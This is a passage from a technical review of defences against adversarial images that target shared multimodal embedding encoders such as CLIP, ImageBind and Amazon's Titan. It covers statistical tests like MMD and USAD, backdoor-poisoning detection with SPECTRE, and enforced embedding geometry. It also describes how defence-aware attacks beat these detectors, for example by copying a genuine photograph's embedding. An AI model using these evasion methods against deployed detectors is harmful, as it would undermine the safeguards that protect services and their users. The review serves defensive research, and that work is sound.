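STL-10 is another set of small photographs in ten classes. Local dimension did worst on both sets, although it had looked like the stronger of the two scores in the GeoDetect tests. Covariance gave no clear advantage over plain neighbour distance. That makes sense when the attacker includes the score in the attack, because the Mahalanobis distance has a smooth gradient that the attacker can use to find which unusual directions to avoid.

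Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector compares each image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network turns these numbers into a score. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.989 against projected gradient descent that ignored the detector and 0.824 when the attack included it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison with the older scores deserves some caution because they were testing rivals to their own method and say little about how the attacks weighed each detector. Still, two groups using different attacks both found that near-perfect detection disappeared once the attacker took the score into account.

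### Does leaving the clean region always increase distance?

GeoDetect also includes a theoretical argument meant to show that altered embeddings lie farther from clean ones on average. It assumes that clean embeddings follow a normal distribution and that the attacker makes the altered ones depart from it as much as possible. A defence-aware attacker instead tries to mislead the model while departing from the clean distribution as little as possible, so the argument doesn't apply to the attacks in the tables above.

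There is a problem even for the attacker it does describe. According to the inventors' derivation, the best altered version of an embedding $z$ is

$$z'=\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z,\qquad\lambda>0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction with variance $s$, this multiplies the embedding's component by $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, which is always less than 1. Every component shrinks, and those in the most-used directions shrink most. Take $\lambda=1$ and two directions with variances 4 and 0.01. The embedding $(2,\,0.1)$ becomes about $(0.4,\,0.099)$. If the clean average is at the origin, the root-mean-square distance to a random clean embedding falls from 2.83 to 2.04, so the supposedly best attack moves *towards* the clean embeddings. With an average far from the origin, the outcome depends on where the average lies.

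The main theorem is more general. It states that if clean embeddings lie within a distance $\alpha$ of some surface and altered ones lie at least $\gamma$ away from it, with $\gamma>3\alpha$, then an altered embedding is farther on average from a random clean embedding than a clean one is.

A sphere of radius 1 is a counterexample. If all clean embeddings lie on its surface, $\alpha$ is zero. The centre is at distance 1 from the surface, which satisfies the condition on $\gamma$, and at distance 1 from every clean embedding. In a space with many dimensions, two random points on the sphere are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, apart. The centre is therefore off the surface but closer on average to the clean embeddings than they are to each other.

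The theorem's stated conditions don't rule this out in general. They require the variance to differ between directions, which excludes a perfect sphere but not a stretched one. The centre of a symmetrical cloud has the smallest average distance to the points in the cloud, however much the cloud is stretched. The requirement $\gamma>3\alpha$ would be enough if clean embeddings were never more than $2\alpha$ apart, because an altered one would be at least $\gamma-\alpha$, and so more than $2\alpha$, from each of them. But two points can both be close to a surface without being close to each other, such as points on opposite sides of a sphere. Adding the missing condition would make the theorem hold, but it would exclude most real collections of photographs, whose embeddings are spread widely along whatever surface they share.

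CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so an attacker can't reach the centre of that sphere, but the same thing can happen on the surface. If clean embeddings of length 1 have a total variance of 0.3, as in the first example, two random ones are typically 0.77 apart. An embedding of length 1 that points in their average direction is typically only 0.57 from a clean one. There may be no photograph with that embedding, but a detector that measures average distance would rate it cleaner than almost any photograph.

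Something similar may have happened on TCL. When an attack targeted the fused embedding without accounting for the detector, the neighbour score's AUC was 0.329 on Flickr30k and 0.339 on COCO, so altered images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than genuine images were. A simpler way for an attacker to get a low score is to copy the embedding of a genuine photograph. All four scores depend only on the embedding, so a perfect copy would get the same scores as the photograph.

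## Testing a batch of inputs against a clean sample

If an attacker sent fifty altered images that all copied the embedding of the same photograph, their embeddings would be nearly identical, unlike those of ordinary photographs. A two-sample test can detect this because it checks whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as a sample of clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which high-dimensional statistics they had in mind for shared embeddings. Candidates include two-sample tests and estimates of mean and covariance that resist contamination. Researchers have tried both mainly on image classifiers.

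### How the test works

The test needs a kernel, a function $k$ that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For single numbers, $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ gives 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at 2 and 0.011 at 3. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups. For clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a batch $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the usual estimate of its square is

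$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}$$

Suppose the clean inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the batch is 3, 4 and 5. The average similarity is 0.449 within each group and 0.101 between them, so the estimate is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696.

A permutation test checks whether 0.696 is larger than chance would usually produce. It pools the six numbers, splits them at random into two new groups of three and computes the estimate again. If both groups came from one distribution, the original grouping would be arbitrary and its estimate would usually not stand out from the others. Splitting the numbers into 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5, for example, gives −0.50. (The estimate can be negative, although the true squared discrepancy can't.) There are 20 possible splits, and only the original and the same split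 with the groups swapped reach 0.696. Chance alone would therefore produce such a value 10% of the time, so a test that allows 5% false alarms has to accept the batch, even though the two groups don't overlap. With four numbers in each group there are 70 splits, and complete separation can lower the probability to 2.9%.

With larger groups, a program tries a random selection of groupings. The method keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for any distribution, as long as clean batches come from the same distribution as the clean sample and their inputs are independent. It does not guarantee how many attacks the test will detect.

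### Three papers on whether it detects attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using the test to detect adversarial inputs. They tried it on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements, and counted an attack as detected only if the test rejected all 200 random batches of a given size. Batches of 50 were usually enough. An attack that changed about 20 pixels of a digit required batches of 100, and the test missed an attack that changed about one pixel even with batches of 500.

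Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must differ statistically from training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. Even if they are right, the difference may be too small for a test on a finite batch to distinguish from chance. The test also responds to harmless differences. The discrepancy between ordinary sets of digits was 0.105. It rose to 0.281 under a one-step attack with a small bound, and to 0.306 when the researchers mirrored the digits.

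When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, the test found no difference. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, because MMD was already among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data. Grosse and colleagues conceded in a note added to their paper that optimisation-based attacks evade their approach.

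Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replied that the earlier studies had used the test badly. They reproduced the failure and blamed it partly on the kernel, which compared raw pixels and had an untuned bandwidth. Their kernel also compares the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They tune it on part of the batch, choosing the settings that make the discrepancy largest relative to its standard deviation, and run the test on the rest. In batches of 500, the new test detected each of the six attacks they tried more often than its rivals did.

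Gao and colleagues also objected that adversarial inputs may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes several from one photograph. Related inputs carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so differences between batches vary more than shuffling accounts for, and the test rejects too often. They replace the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated from one input to the next. Extra rejections of adversarial batches would do a defender little harm, so the correction probably matters most for related clean inputs, such as successive frames from a camera.

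Gao and colleagues also attacked their own test. When the attack aimed both to mislead the classifier and to reduce the discrepancy the test measures, 61.34% of the images still fooled the classifier, down from 100%, and the test still detected them. But they attacked a version of the test with fixed kernel settings, reasoning that the real test tunes its kernel separately for each batch. An attacker who knows the tuning procedure could run it while searching for adversarial images, so how well the full test would detect such an attack remains unknown.

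The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Carlini and Wagner ruled out only tests that hadn't been significantly modified, and using the classifier's internal features is a significant modification.

### Why more dimensions make the test weaker

The power of a test is the share of real differences that it detects. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that the power of tests like MMD drops polynomially as the number of dimensions grows. For a fair comparison, they require that the difference to be detected not grow with each added dimension, because that growth can make a test appear to cope well with many dimensions. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored.

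A simple case shows the effect. With the kernel $k(x,y)=x\cdot y$, MMD is just the distance between the two averages. Suppose clean embeddings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ directions, and an attack shifts the average by 1 in a single direction. For two groups of $n$ inputs, the shift adds 1 to the squared distance, while chance makes that distance vary with a standard deviation of

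$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{n}$$

With 50 inputs in each group, this is 0.57 for 100 dimensions and 5.7 for 10,000. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test would detect the shift about 54% of the time in 100 dimensions, 14% in the 1,024 dimensions of an ImageBind embedding, and 7% in 10,000. If the number of dimensions increases a hundredfold, the defender needs ten times as many inputs to keep the same detection rate.

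If the defender knew which direction to examine, they could detect the shift almost every time with the same 50 inputs, however many other directions there were. This helps explain why using the classifier's features improved the test. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, while the second-to-last layer of a small classifier may have 64, and the classifier's answer depends only on those 64. An embedding shared by many applications is harder to reduce this way, because any direction may matter to one of them.

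### USAD and its two statistics

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (*USAD*, 2026) observe that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average. They expect attacks to leave clearer traces in how widely the features spread and how unstable they are under noise, so they test for both directly.

Their variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the two groups. The spread of a group is the average similarity of an input to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel, minus the average similarity between different inputs:

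$$V(X)=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)},\qquad \mathrm{VD}=\bigl(V(X)-V(Y)\bigr)^2$$

With the kernel from the first example, the sample 0, 1, 2 has a spread of 0.55, while the sample −1, 1, 3 has the same average and a spread of 0.91. The estimated squared MMD between them is −0.29, which gives no sign of a difference. With enough inputs, MMD would also detect the difference.

The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how the classifier's features vary when each input is slightly perturbed. The detector makes 200 copies of each image with slight random noise, runs them through the classifier and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then uses MMD to compare the batch's matrices with the clean sample's. Roth and colleagues' noise test relied on a similar instability, but measured it in the class scores of one image at a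 time.

USAD combines the two numbers in a vector $T$ and computes

$$T^\top\Sigma^{-1}T$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how VD and PCD vary together across clean batches. A permutation test sets the threshold.

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 with a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the power against batches containing only adversarial images, with perturbations bounded by 4/255. "Included" means that the attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the statistic being evaluated.

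| Statistic | Attacker's objective | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Statistic ignored | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| PCD | Statistic ignored | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| PCD | Statistic included | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| VD | Statistic ignored | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | Statistic included | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
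| USAD | Statistic ignored | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | Statistic included | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

USAD needed far fewer images than the earlier test when attackers ignored the statistic, but smaller changes were harder to detect. With changes bounded at 1/255, USAD rejected only 29.8% of batches of 50 AutoAttack images.

The defence-aware results for USAD look very good, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as strong robustness. But the attack took only five steps, and its objective had no adjustable weight between the loss and the statistic. The balance between the two therefore depended on the statistic's scale, which differs between VD, PCD and USAD. Attacks on VD alone reduced its power to 0.186, so it is surprising that attacks on the combination achieved so little. Suppressing both statistics at once may be difficult, or five badly balanced steps may have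 been too few.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the search was at least part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for small changes, and gave it 200 steps per image. USAD then detected 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images, and PCD alone detected 41.5%. A recent detector that judges single images caught none, so Zhou and colleagues call USAD substantially more robust, though it still missed more than half of the batches.

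Some of the drop in power may come from the smaller changes. Their average Euclidean size was 0.072, whereas a bound of 4/255 permits up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 picture. This doesn't help a defender much, since an attacker can use the smallest change that works. Larger batches might restore the power, as they did against the five-step attack, but Zhou and colleagues report results for this attack only at 50 images.

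The test can also mistake ordinary changes in traffic for attacks. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, PCD rejected 7.8% of its clean batches and VD rejected 9.8%. With thresholds strict enough to reject only 1% of those batches, both statistics still detected over 99% of ordinary attacks. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well these stricter thresholds detect attacks that target the statistic.

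### One adversarial input among many clean ones

So far, every image in an attacked batch was adversarial. On a real service an attacker's input would probably arrive among many from ordinary users. If a share $\eta$ of the batch is adversarial, with clean distribution $P$ and adversarial distribution $A$, the average embedding of the mixture moves only that share of the way from clean to adversarial, and so

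$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl(P,\,(1-\eta)P+\eta A\bigr)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)$$

If one input in a batch of 50 is adversarial, the squared discrepancy is 1/2,500 of what it would be if all 50 were. A true value of 0.696 for the fully adversarial batch would fall to less than 0.0003, far below the random variation between clean batches.

Zhou and colleagues measured what happens to USAD when clean images dilute the attack. These figures are for a bound of 8/255, twice that of the main experiments, and a clean sample of 100 images:

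| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

When one image in a batch of 50 was adversarial, USAD rejected 5.0% of batches. This is the same as its false alarm rate, so the attacker didn't need to evade the detector.

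Enlarging the batch has limited benefit if the clean sample stays the same size. The precision of the test depends on the effective sample size, $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the size of the clean sample and $m$ the size of the batch. With 100 clean images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it stays below 100 however large the batch is. If the share of adversarial images is halved, keeping the same power requires roughly four times the effective sample size.

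A rejection doesn't show which input caused it either. Suppose a service receives a million clean inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would reject about 1,000 clean batches a day, and blocking them would turn away 50,000 harmless inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs in a rejected batch by how much each contributes to the statistic, or passing the batch to a detector for single inputs. But the guaranteed false alarm rate applies only to whole batches, and the second detector would have to withstand an informed attacker on its own. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that works alongside such detectors. It seems best suited to noticing a large campaign, or to checking data before someone trains a model on it.

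### Finding poisoned examples in a contaminated sample

A two-sample test needs a clean sample to compare the batch with. Someone who collects training data from the internet may not have one, because an attacker could have planted examples in the data. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the planted images carry a small mark and a wrong label, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the mark appears.

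Planted examples also distort the statistics defenders use to find them. Suppose 90% of the values in a sample are clean, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% all equal 6. The overall average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 2.0, so the planted values appear only 2.7 standard deviations out. Defenders can instead use robust statistics, which are estimates that a minority of bad values can't move far. The median here is 0.14, and the median distance from it gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.15, so the planted values are 5.1 standard deviations out.

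In high dimensions, planted examples can deviate slightly in every coordinate, so that no single coordinate looks unusual but the deviations add up to a large one in a combined direction. Taking the median of each coordinate isn't enough to prevent this. A robust estimate of the whole covariance matrix has to limit the influence of bad examples in all directions at once.

Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh used such an estimate in SPECTRE, a defence against backdoors published in 2021. An earlier method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for a direction of unusually large variation that poisoned examples create in the features of a class. SPECTRE rescales the features with a robust covariance matrix so that clean examples have about the same spread in every direction. This makes a modest deviation shared by many poisoned examples much easier to see.

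SPECTRE works better on some datasets than on others. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against DOORPING, an attack that plants a backdoor while a program condenses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples from clean ones on a set of house-number pictures but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL-10 never exceeded 50%. The paper applied SPECTRE only to the class that the attacker had targeted, which made the task easier.

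For shared embeddings, robust covariance estimation could help a defender whose only reference set is past user inputs, some of which may be illusions. It would keep a minority of illusions from distorting the mean and covariance used in a Mahalanobis distance. But SPECTRE relies on many poisoned examples in one dataset deviating in the same direction, which a single illusion at run time doesn't provide.

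### What a single input leaves of the test

A defender who has to decide about each input on arrival has a batch of one. VD is then undefined, because one input has no spread. In the formula for MMD, the term for similarities within the batch disappears as well, and the term for the clean sample doesn't depend on the new input $y$. All that remains is

$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x_i,y)$$

With a Gaussian kernel this is the kernel density score multiplied by −2. The two-sample test therefore becomes an anomaly score for single embeddings, and defence-aware attacks have already weakened that score on CLIP. Grosse and colleagues tried their test on single inputs in 2017 and could not get confident results.

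A defender can still limit false alarms when testing a single input. They can compute the score for 99 clean inputs that weren't used to set up the detector, and reject a new input only if its score is more anomalous than all of theirs. If the new input is clean and comes from the same distribution, it will be rejected at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any score, even one that can't detect attacks, so the defender still needs a score that an attacker can't push into the clean range.

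PCD is a more promising starting point because it already makes a small sample from each input. One image and its 200 noisy copies give a covariance matrix, which a detector could compare with the matrices of clean images. The attacker could optimise against this comparison too, by computing usable gradients through both the noise and the covariance matrix. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal analysis of single inputs to future work, and all their PCD results against defence-aware attacks use batches of at least ten inputs.

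## Giving each modality its own region of the embedding space

The detectors in the last two sections take the encoder as it is and compare new embeddings with clean ones. A defender who can train the encoder can instead decide in advance where clean embeddings may lie. Zhang and colleagues suggest "enforcing a specific geometry for each modality" as future work but give no design. In the simplest version, training would place all images in one region of the shared space and all texts in another, and the detector would reject any image whose embedding fell outside the image region. If an illusion starts as a photograph of a dog and aims at the text "a photo of a wolf", its embedding moves towards the texts and might have to leave the image region.

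### The gap that ordinary training leaves

Contrastive training already separates images from text to some extent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, a distance they named the modality gap. The embeddings have length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart.

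Part of the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training starts. An untrained network sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two images in an untrained ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random starting weights give cones that point in different directions, so two encoders start out apart. Training preserves the separation. In a model that Liang and colleagues trained from scratch, the gap began at 1.19 and ended at 1.30. In a second model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the gap to 0.04, but training widened it again to 0.75. The gap also depends on the temperature in the loss. At CLIP's value of 1/100, pushing the two groups together increased the loss, while fine-tuning at 1/10 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

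Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training, mismatched pairs and biased training data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removed several proposed causes and still produced a gap, and concludes that contrastive training itself creates it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says only that the two kinds of embedding "tend to occupy distinct regions". Nobody designed this tendency, and it depends on the temperature, so it is a weak basis for a security check.

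*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) describes the two regions in more detail. Levi and Gilboa examined CLIP's 512-number embeddings before the last step scales them to length 1. The photograph embeddings were on average 7.59 from their mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so they form a thin shell with nothing near its centre. The shell is longer in some directions than in others, making it an ellipsoid. Captions form a second ellipsoid, and neither is centred on the origin. Two of the 512 numbers were enough to tell every photograph from every caption in their test set.

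A check on average distance would accept an embedding at the centre of the clean images, but a check against the shell could reject it, because it lies about 17 standard deviations inside the shell. The detector would have to use the embedding before scaling, because scaling discards its length.

The two numbers that separate photographs from captions are less useful. They worked perfectly on clean inputs, but an attacker who knew about them could hold both constant and change the other 510. Levi and Gilboa also found that common subjects lie close to the average and rare ones farther out, so a detector that measured similarity to the average would probably wrongly reject unusual photographs more often than common ones.

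### What enforced regions could add

A small model shows what a defender could gain by enforcing the separation. Suppose the encoder reserves one coordinate as a tag, which is $a$ for every image and $-a$ for every text, and uses the rest for content. An image and a text then have the embeddings

$$\bigl(a,\;\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigl(-a,\;\sqrt{1-a^2}\,w\bigr)$$

where $u$ and $w$ are content vectors of length 1. Their cosine similarity is

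$$(1-a^2)\,u\cdot w-a^2$$

An image that keeps its tag can't have a similarity above $1-2a^2$ with any text, even if its content matches perfectly. If the contents average to zero, the two modalities are $2a$ apart, so CLIP's gap of 0.82 corresponds to $a=0.41$ and a ceiling of 0.66. The strongest illusions on ImageBind at 16/255 had an average alignment of 0.955, so they would have to lose much of that alignment to stay in such a region. With $a=0.6$ the ceiling drops to 0.28, but genuine pairs also become less similar.

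This design would be compatible with the contrastive loss. The tag lowers every image–text similarity by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged, and a lower temperature compensates for the factor $1-a^2$. Limited evidence suggests that accuracy may fall only slightly. When Liang and colleagues widened the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings from 0.82 to 0.97, top-1 accuracy in their test fell by only 0.0008. However, they shifted the embeddings of a finished model rather than training a new one.

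Zhang and colleagues note that their suggestion may conflict with the requirement that inputs with similar meanings have nearby embeddings whatever their modality, which they argue should make the encoders' ranges overlap. Separate regions can meet this requirement only if "nearby" means nearer than the alternatives, which is how classification and retrieval already use similarity. A program that requires a fixed minimum similarity would need a new threshold.

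### Classifiers trained towards fixed centres

Enforced geometry has a tested precedent in classifiers. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) introduced class centres that are computed before training and stay fixed. The centres all have the same length and are placed so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With $L$ classes and enough dimensions, every pair of centres has a cosine similarity of $-1/(L-1)$, so ten classes give angles of about 96 degrees.

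Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to send each image straight to the centre of its class. For an image with feature vector $z$ and class centre $\mu_y$, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\,\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

The usual loss only compares class scores with one another, and Pang and colleagues argue that this lets the features spread thinly through the space. They expected dense clusters to help because robust training seems to need more examples, and a dense cluster gives each image more neighbours.

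Their network classified 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to an ordinary network's 92.9%. They ran a 50-step search at 8/255 that pushed each image's features away from the correct centre. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary network under a standard attack. With random centres, accuracy was 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from the clustering rather than the careful spacing.

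Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to under 0.5% at the same bound. They first noticed that the highest class score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With scores so far apart, the network gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the standard attack loss has almost no gradient to follow. They therefore minimised

$$\|z(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class $i$, where $z(x')$ is the feature vector of the altered image. This sends the image straight to another class's centre.

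Pang and colleagues had also run a targeted attack that minimised half of this quantity, so Tramèr and colleagues are not quite right that the defence had no adaptive evaluation. Accuracy under that attack was 26.6%, so the objective can't explain why the two results differ. A more likely reason is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for each image, although the two searches may have differed in other ways.

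The fixed centres gave the attacker exact points to aim for. Training had clustered the clean images but hadn't stopped altered ones from moving between clusters. Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with training on adversarial examples, which gave 53.5% accuracy in the 50-step test, against 47.8% for adversarial training with the usual loss. Enforced geometry may therefore help when another method limits that movement. The 53.5% needs checking with a stronger attack, though, because doubling the perturbation bound lowered it only to 45.1%, while accuracy with the usual loss fell to 16.0%.

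### Changing the content without leaving the region

With modality regions, an attacker doesn't have to leave the image region to fool a classifier, because photographs of dogs and wolves both belong there. With class regions, the attacker would have to cross from one region to another. In the model with the tag, $a$ is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label comes first. The program picks the label with the largest $u\cdot w$, so the attacker only has to change $u$.

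The attacker doesn't have to get unusually close to the target text either. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a query-only attack. It made random changes within 16/255 and kept those that raised the similarity to the target label relative to the other labels. In most runs it stopped as soon as the classifier gave the attacker's label. Titan, in the table below, is a commercial Amazon encoder whose inner workings the attackers couldn't see.

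| Encoder | Organic alignment | Alignment of illusions | Success in classification | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.291 | 0.261 | 98% | 18,942 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.141 | 0.167 | 100% | 4,112 |
| Titan | 0.465 | 0.402 | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan, starting from illusions made on open encoders | 0.465 | 0.422 | 42% | 18,019 |

On ImageBind, the illusions were less similar to the target label than a genuine photograph usually is. A detector that rejected images for suspiciously high alignment would therefore have to reject many genuine photographs to catch the illusions. The plain attack on Titan costs only about $1.25 per image.

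These figures don't show that the illusions stayed in the image region, because an embedding can have an ordinary similarity to one text while lying far from all photographs in other directions. Nobody measured whether they did. A ceiling on alignment would also give some protection to other uses of the embeddings, such as image generation. When Zhang and colleagues generated new pictures from the ImageBind embeddings in the table, a classifier never gave the attacker's label as its first choice. The target appeared in 38% of the generated pictures only after they let the attack use all 100,000 queries, which raised alignment to 0.366.

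### Copying the embedding of a genuine photograph

An attacker's safest option is to give an altered image the same embedding as a genuine one, much as the attack on the noise test matched the class scores of a clean image. Sabour and colleagues published such attacks in 2016 and called them feature adversaries. To pass a dog off as a wolf, for example, the attacker takes a genuine photograph of a wolf and alters the dog image, within the perturbation bound, to minimise the distance between their embeddings. If the distance reaches zero, a detector that relies on the embedding alone can't reject the altered dog image without also rejecting the wolf. An attacker who exactly copied the embeddings of randomly chosen clean photographs would make the true positive rate equal the false positive rate at every threshold, for an AUC of 0.5. A near copy works almost as well if the anomaly score changes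 gradually.

Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that uses the features of an existing network and has its own detector. Minimising the detector's statistic directly was slow and didn't work. Copying the features of a clean image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

A copied embedding isn't always enough in a shared space. ImageBind gives genuine ImageNet photographs the correct label only 67% of the time, and AudioCLIP only 27%, so the attacker should choose a photograph that the system labels correctly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, found that aiming only at an example in the input's own modality worked poorly for matching across modalities. Their Proxy Targeted Attack aims at both kinds of example:

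$$\min_{x'}\;1-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(E(x'),E(y_j)\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl\|E(x')-E(x_i)\bigr\|_2$$

The $y_j$ are several texts that describe the target, and the $x_i$ are genuine images related to it. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much staying near those images counts relative to matching the texts. These two goals conflict more as the modality gap widens.

They tested the attack on LanguageBind, another set of encoders with a shared embedding space, using four standard anomaly detectors and 100 reference points. All four ranked ordinary illusions as the most anomalous inputs, at about the first percentile on average. The new illusions for classification ranked between the 22nd and 71st percentiles, well inside the normal range. Those for retrieval ranked only between the 3rd and 9th, so a detector might still catch many of them. These average ranks show that an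 attack can match an input to the wrong text while keeping its embedding near those of genuine images, but they don't give detection rates.

This argument does not apply to a detector that uses more than the embedding. Two images with the same embedding still have different pixels, and their embeddings may differ after blurring or added noise. However, that evidence does not come from the regions, and an attacker can optimise against it too.

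### Limiting how far an embedding can move

A geometry that prevents copying has to restrict where altered images can go. Let $\gamma$ be the farthest that any permitted change can move a clean input's embedding:

$$\gamma=\max_{x}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|E(x')-E(x)\|_2$$

Suppose also that clean inputs with different meanings are always more than $2\gamma$ apart. If $x'$ is an altered dog, $x$ its original and $x_t$ a wolf, the triangle inequality gives

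$$\|E(x')-E(x_t)\|\;\ge\;\|E(x)-E(x_t)\|-\|E(x')-E(x)\|\;>\;2\gamma-\gamma=\gamma$$

The altered dog is at most $\gamma$ from its original and more than $\gamma$ from every wolf. If $\gamma=0.3$ and a dog and a wolf are 0.7 apart, the altered dog stays at least 0.4 from the wolf. If the two originals were only 0.5 apart, the altered dog could get within 0.2 of the wolf. Its embedding still couldn't match the wolf's, but it could match an altered wolf's. If an encoder met the full condition, a program could also classify altered images correctly by the nearest clean example, so a detector for them would be redundant.

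Separating the modalities doesn't help to meet the condition. In the model with the tag, the factor $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ shrinks the distances between meanings and the movement of an altered image's content by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same however wide the gap between the modalities is.

Existing encoders are far from meeting the condition. The white-box attack of Zhang and colleagues on ImageBind allows a rough estimate of how far. Photographs started with an average alignment of 0.089 with the target text, an angle of about 85 degrees. At 16/255 the alignment reached 0.955, or 17 degrees, so the embeddings must have turned by at least 68 degrees, which is a distance of 1.11. The same calculation for each bound gives these estimates:

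| Perturbation bound | Alignment reached | $\gamma$ is at least | Different meanings must be farther apart than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.574 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 4/255 | 0.868 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 8/255 | 0.924 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.955 | 1.11 | 2.23 |

The last two rows are impossible because no two embeddings of length 1 are more than 2 apart. The row for 4/255 allows only two meanings, since three such embeddings can't all be more than 1.73 apart. A thousand equally spaced classes could be at most about 1.41 apart, so $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.71. Only the smallest bound in the table might allow that, and it would still require classes to be 1.03 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.47. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between photographs in a CLIP image encoder, and photographs of dogs and wolves are presumably more similar than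 that.

Classification by text labels puts an even stricter limit on $\gamma$. The correct label's lead over a wrong one is the dot product of the image embedding with the difference between the two label embeddings, so an attack can change it by up to $\gamma$ times the distance between them. On ImageBind, the correct label leads a random wrong one by about 0.20 on average. With that lead and label embeddings 1 apart, $\gamma$ has to stay below 0.20 to guarantee the correct answer, but even the smallest perturbation in the table moves embeddings by at least 0.52.

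### Whether one bound can match human judgement

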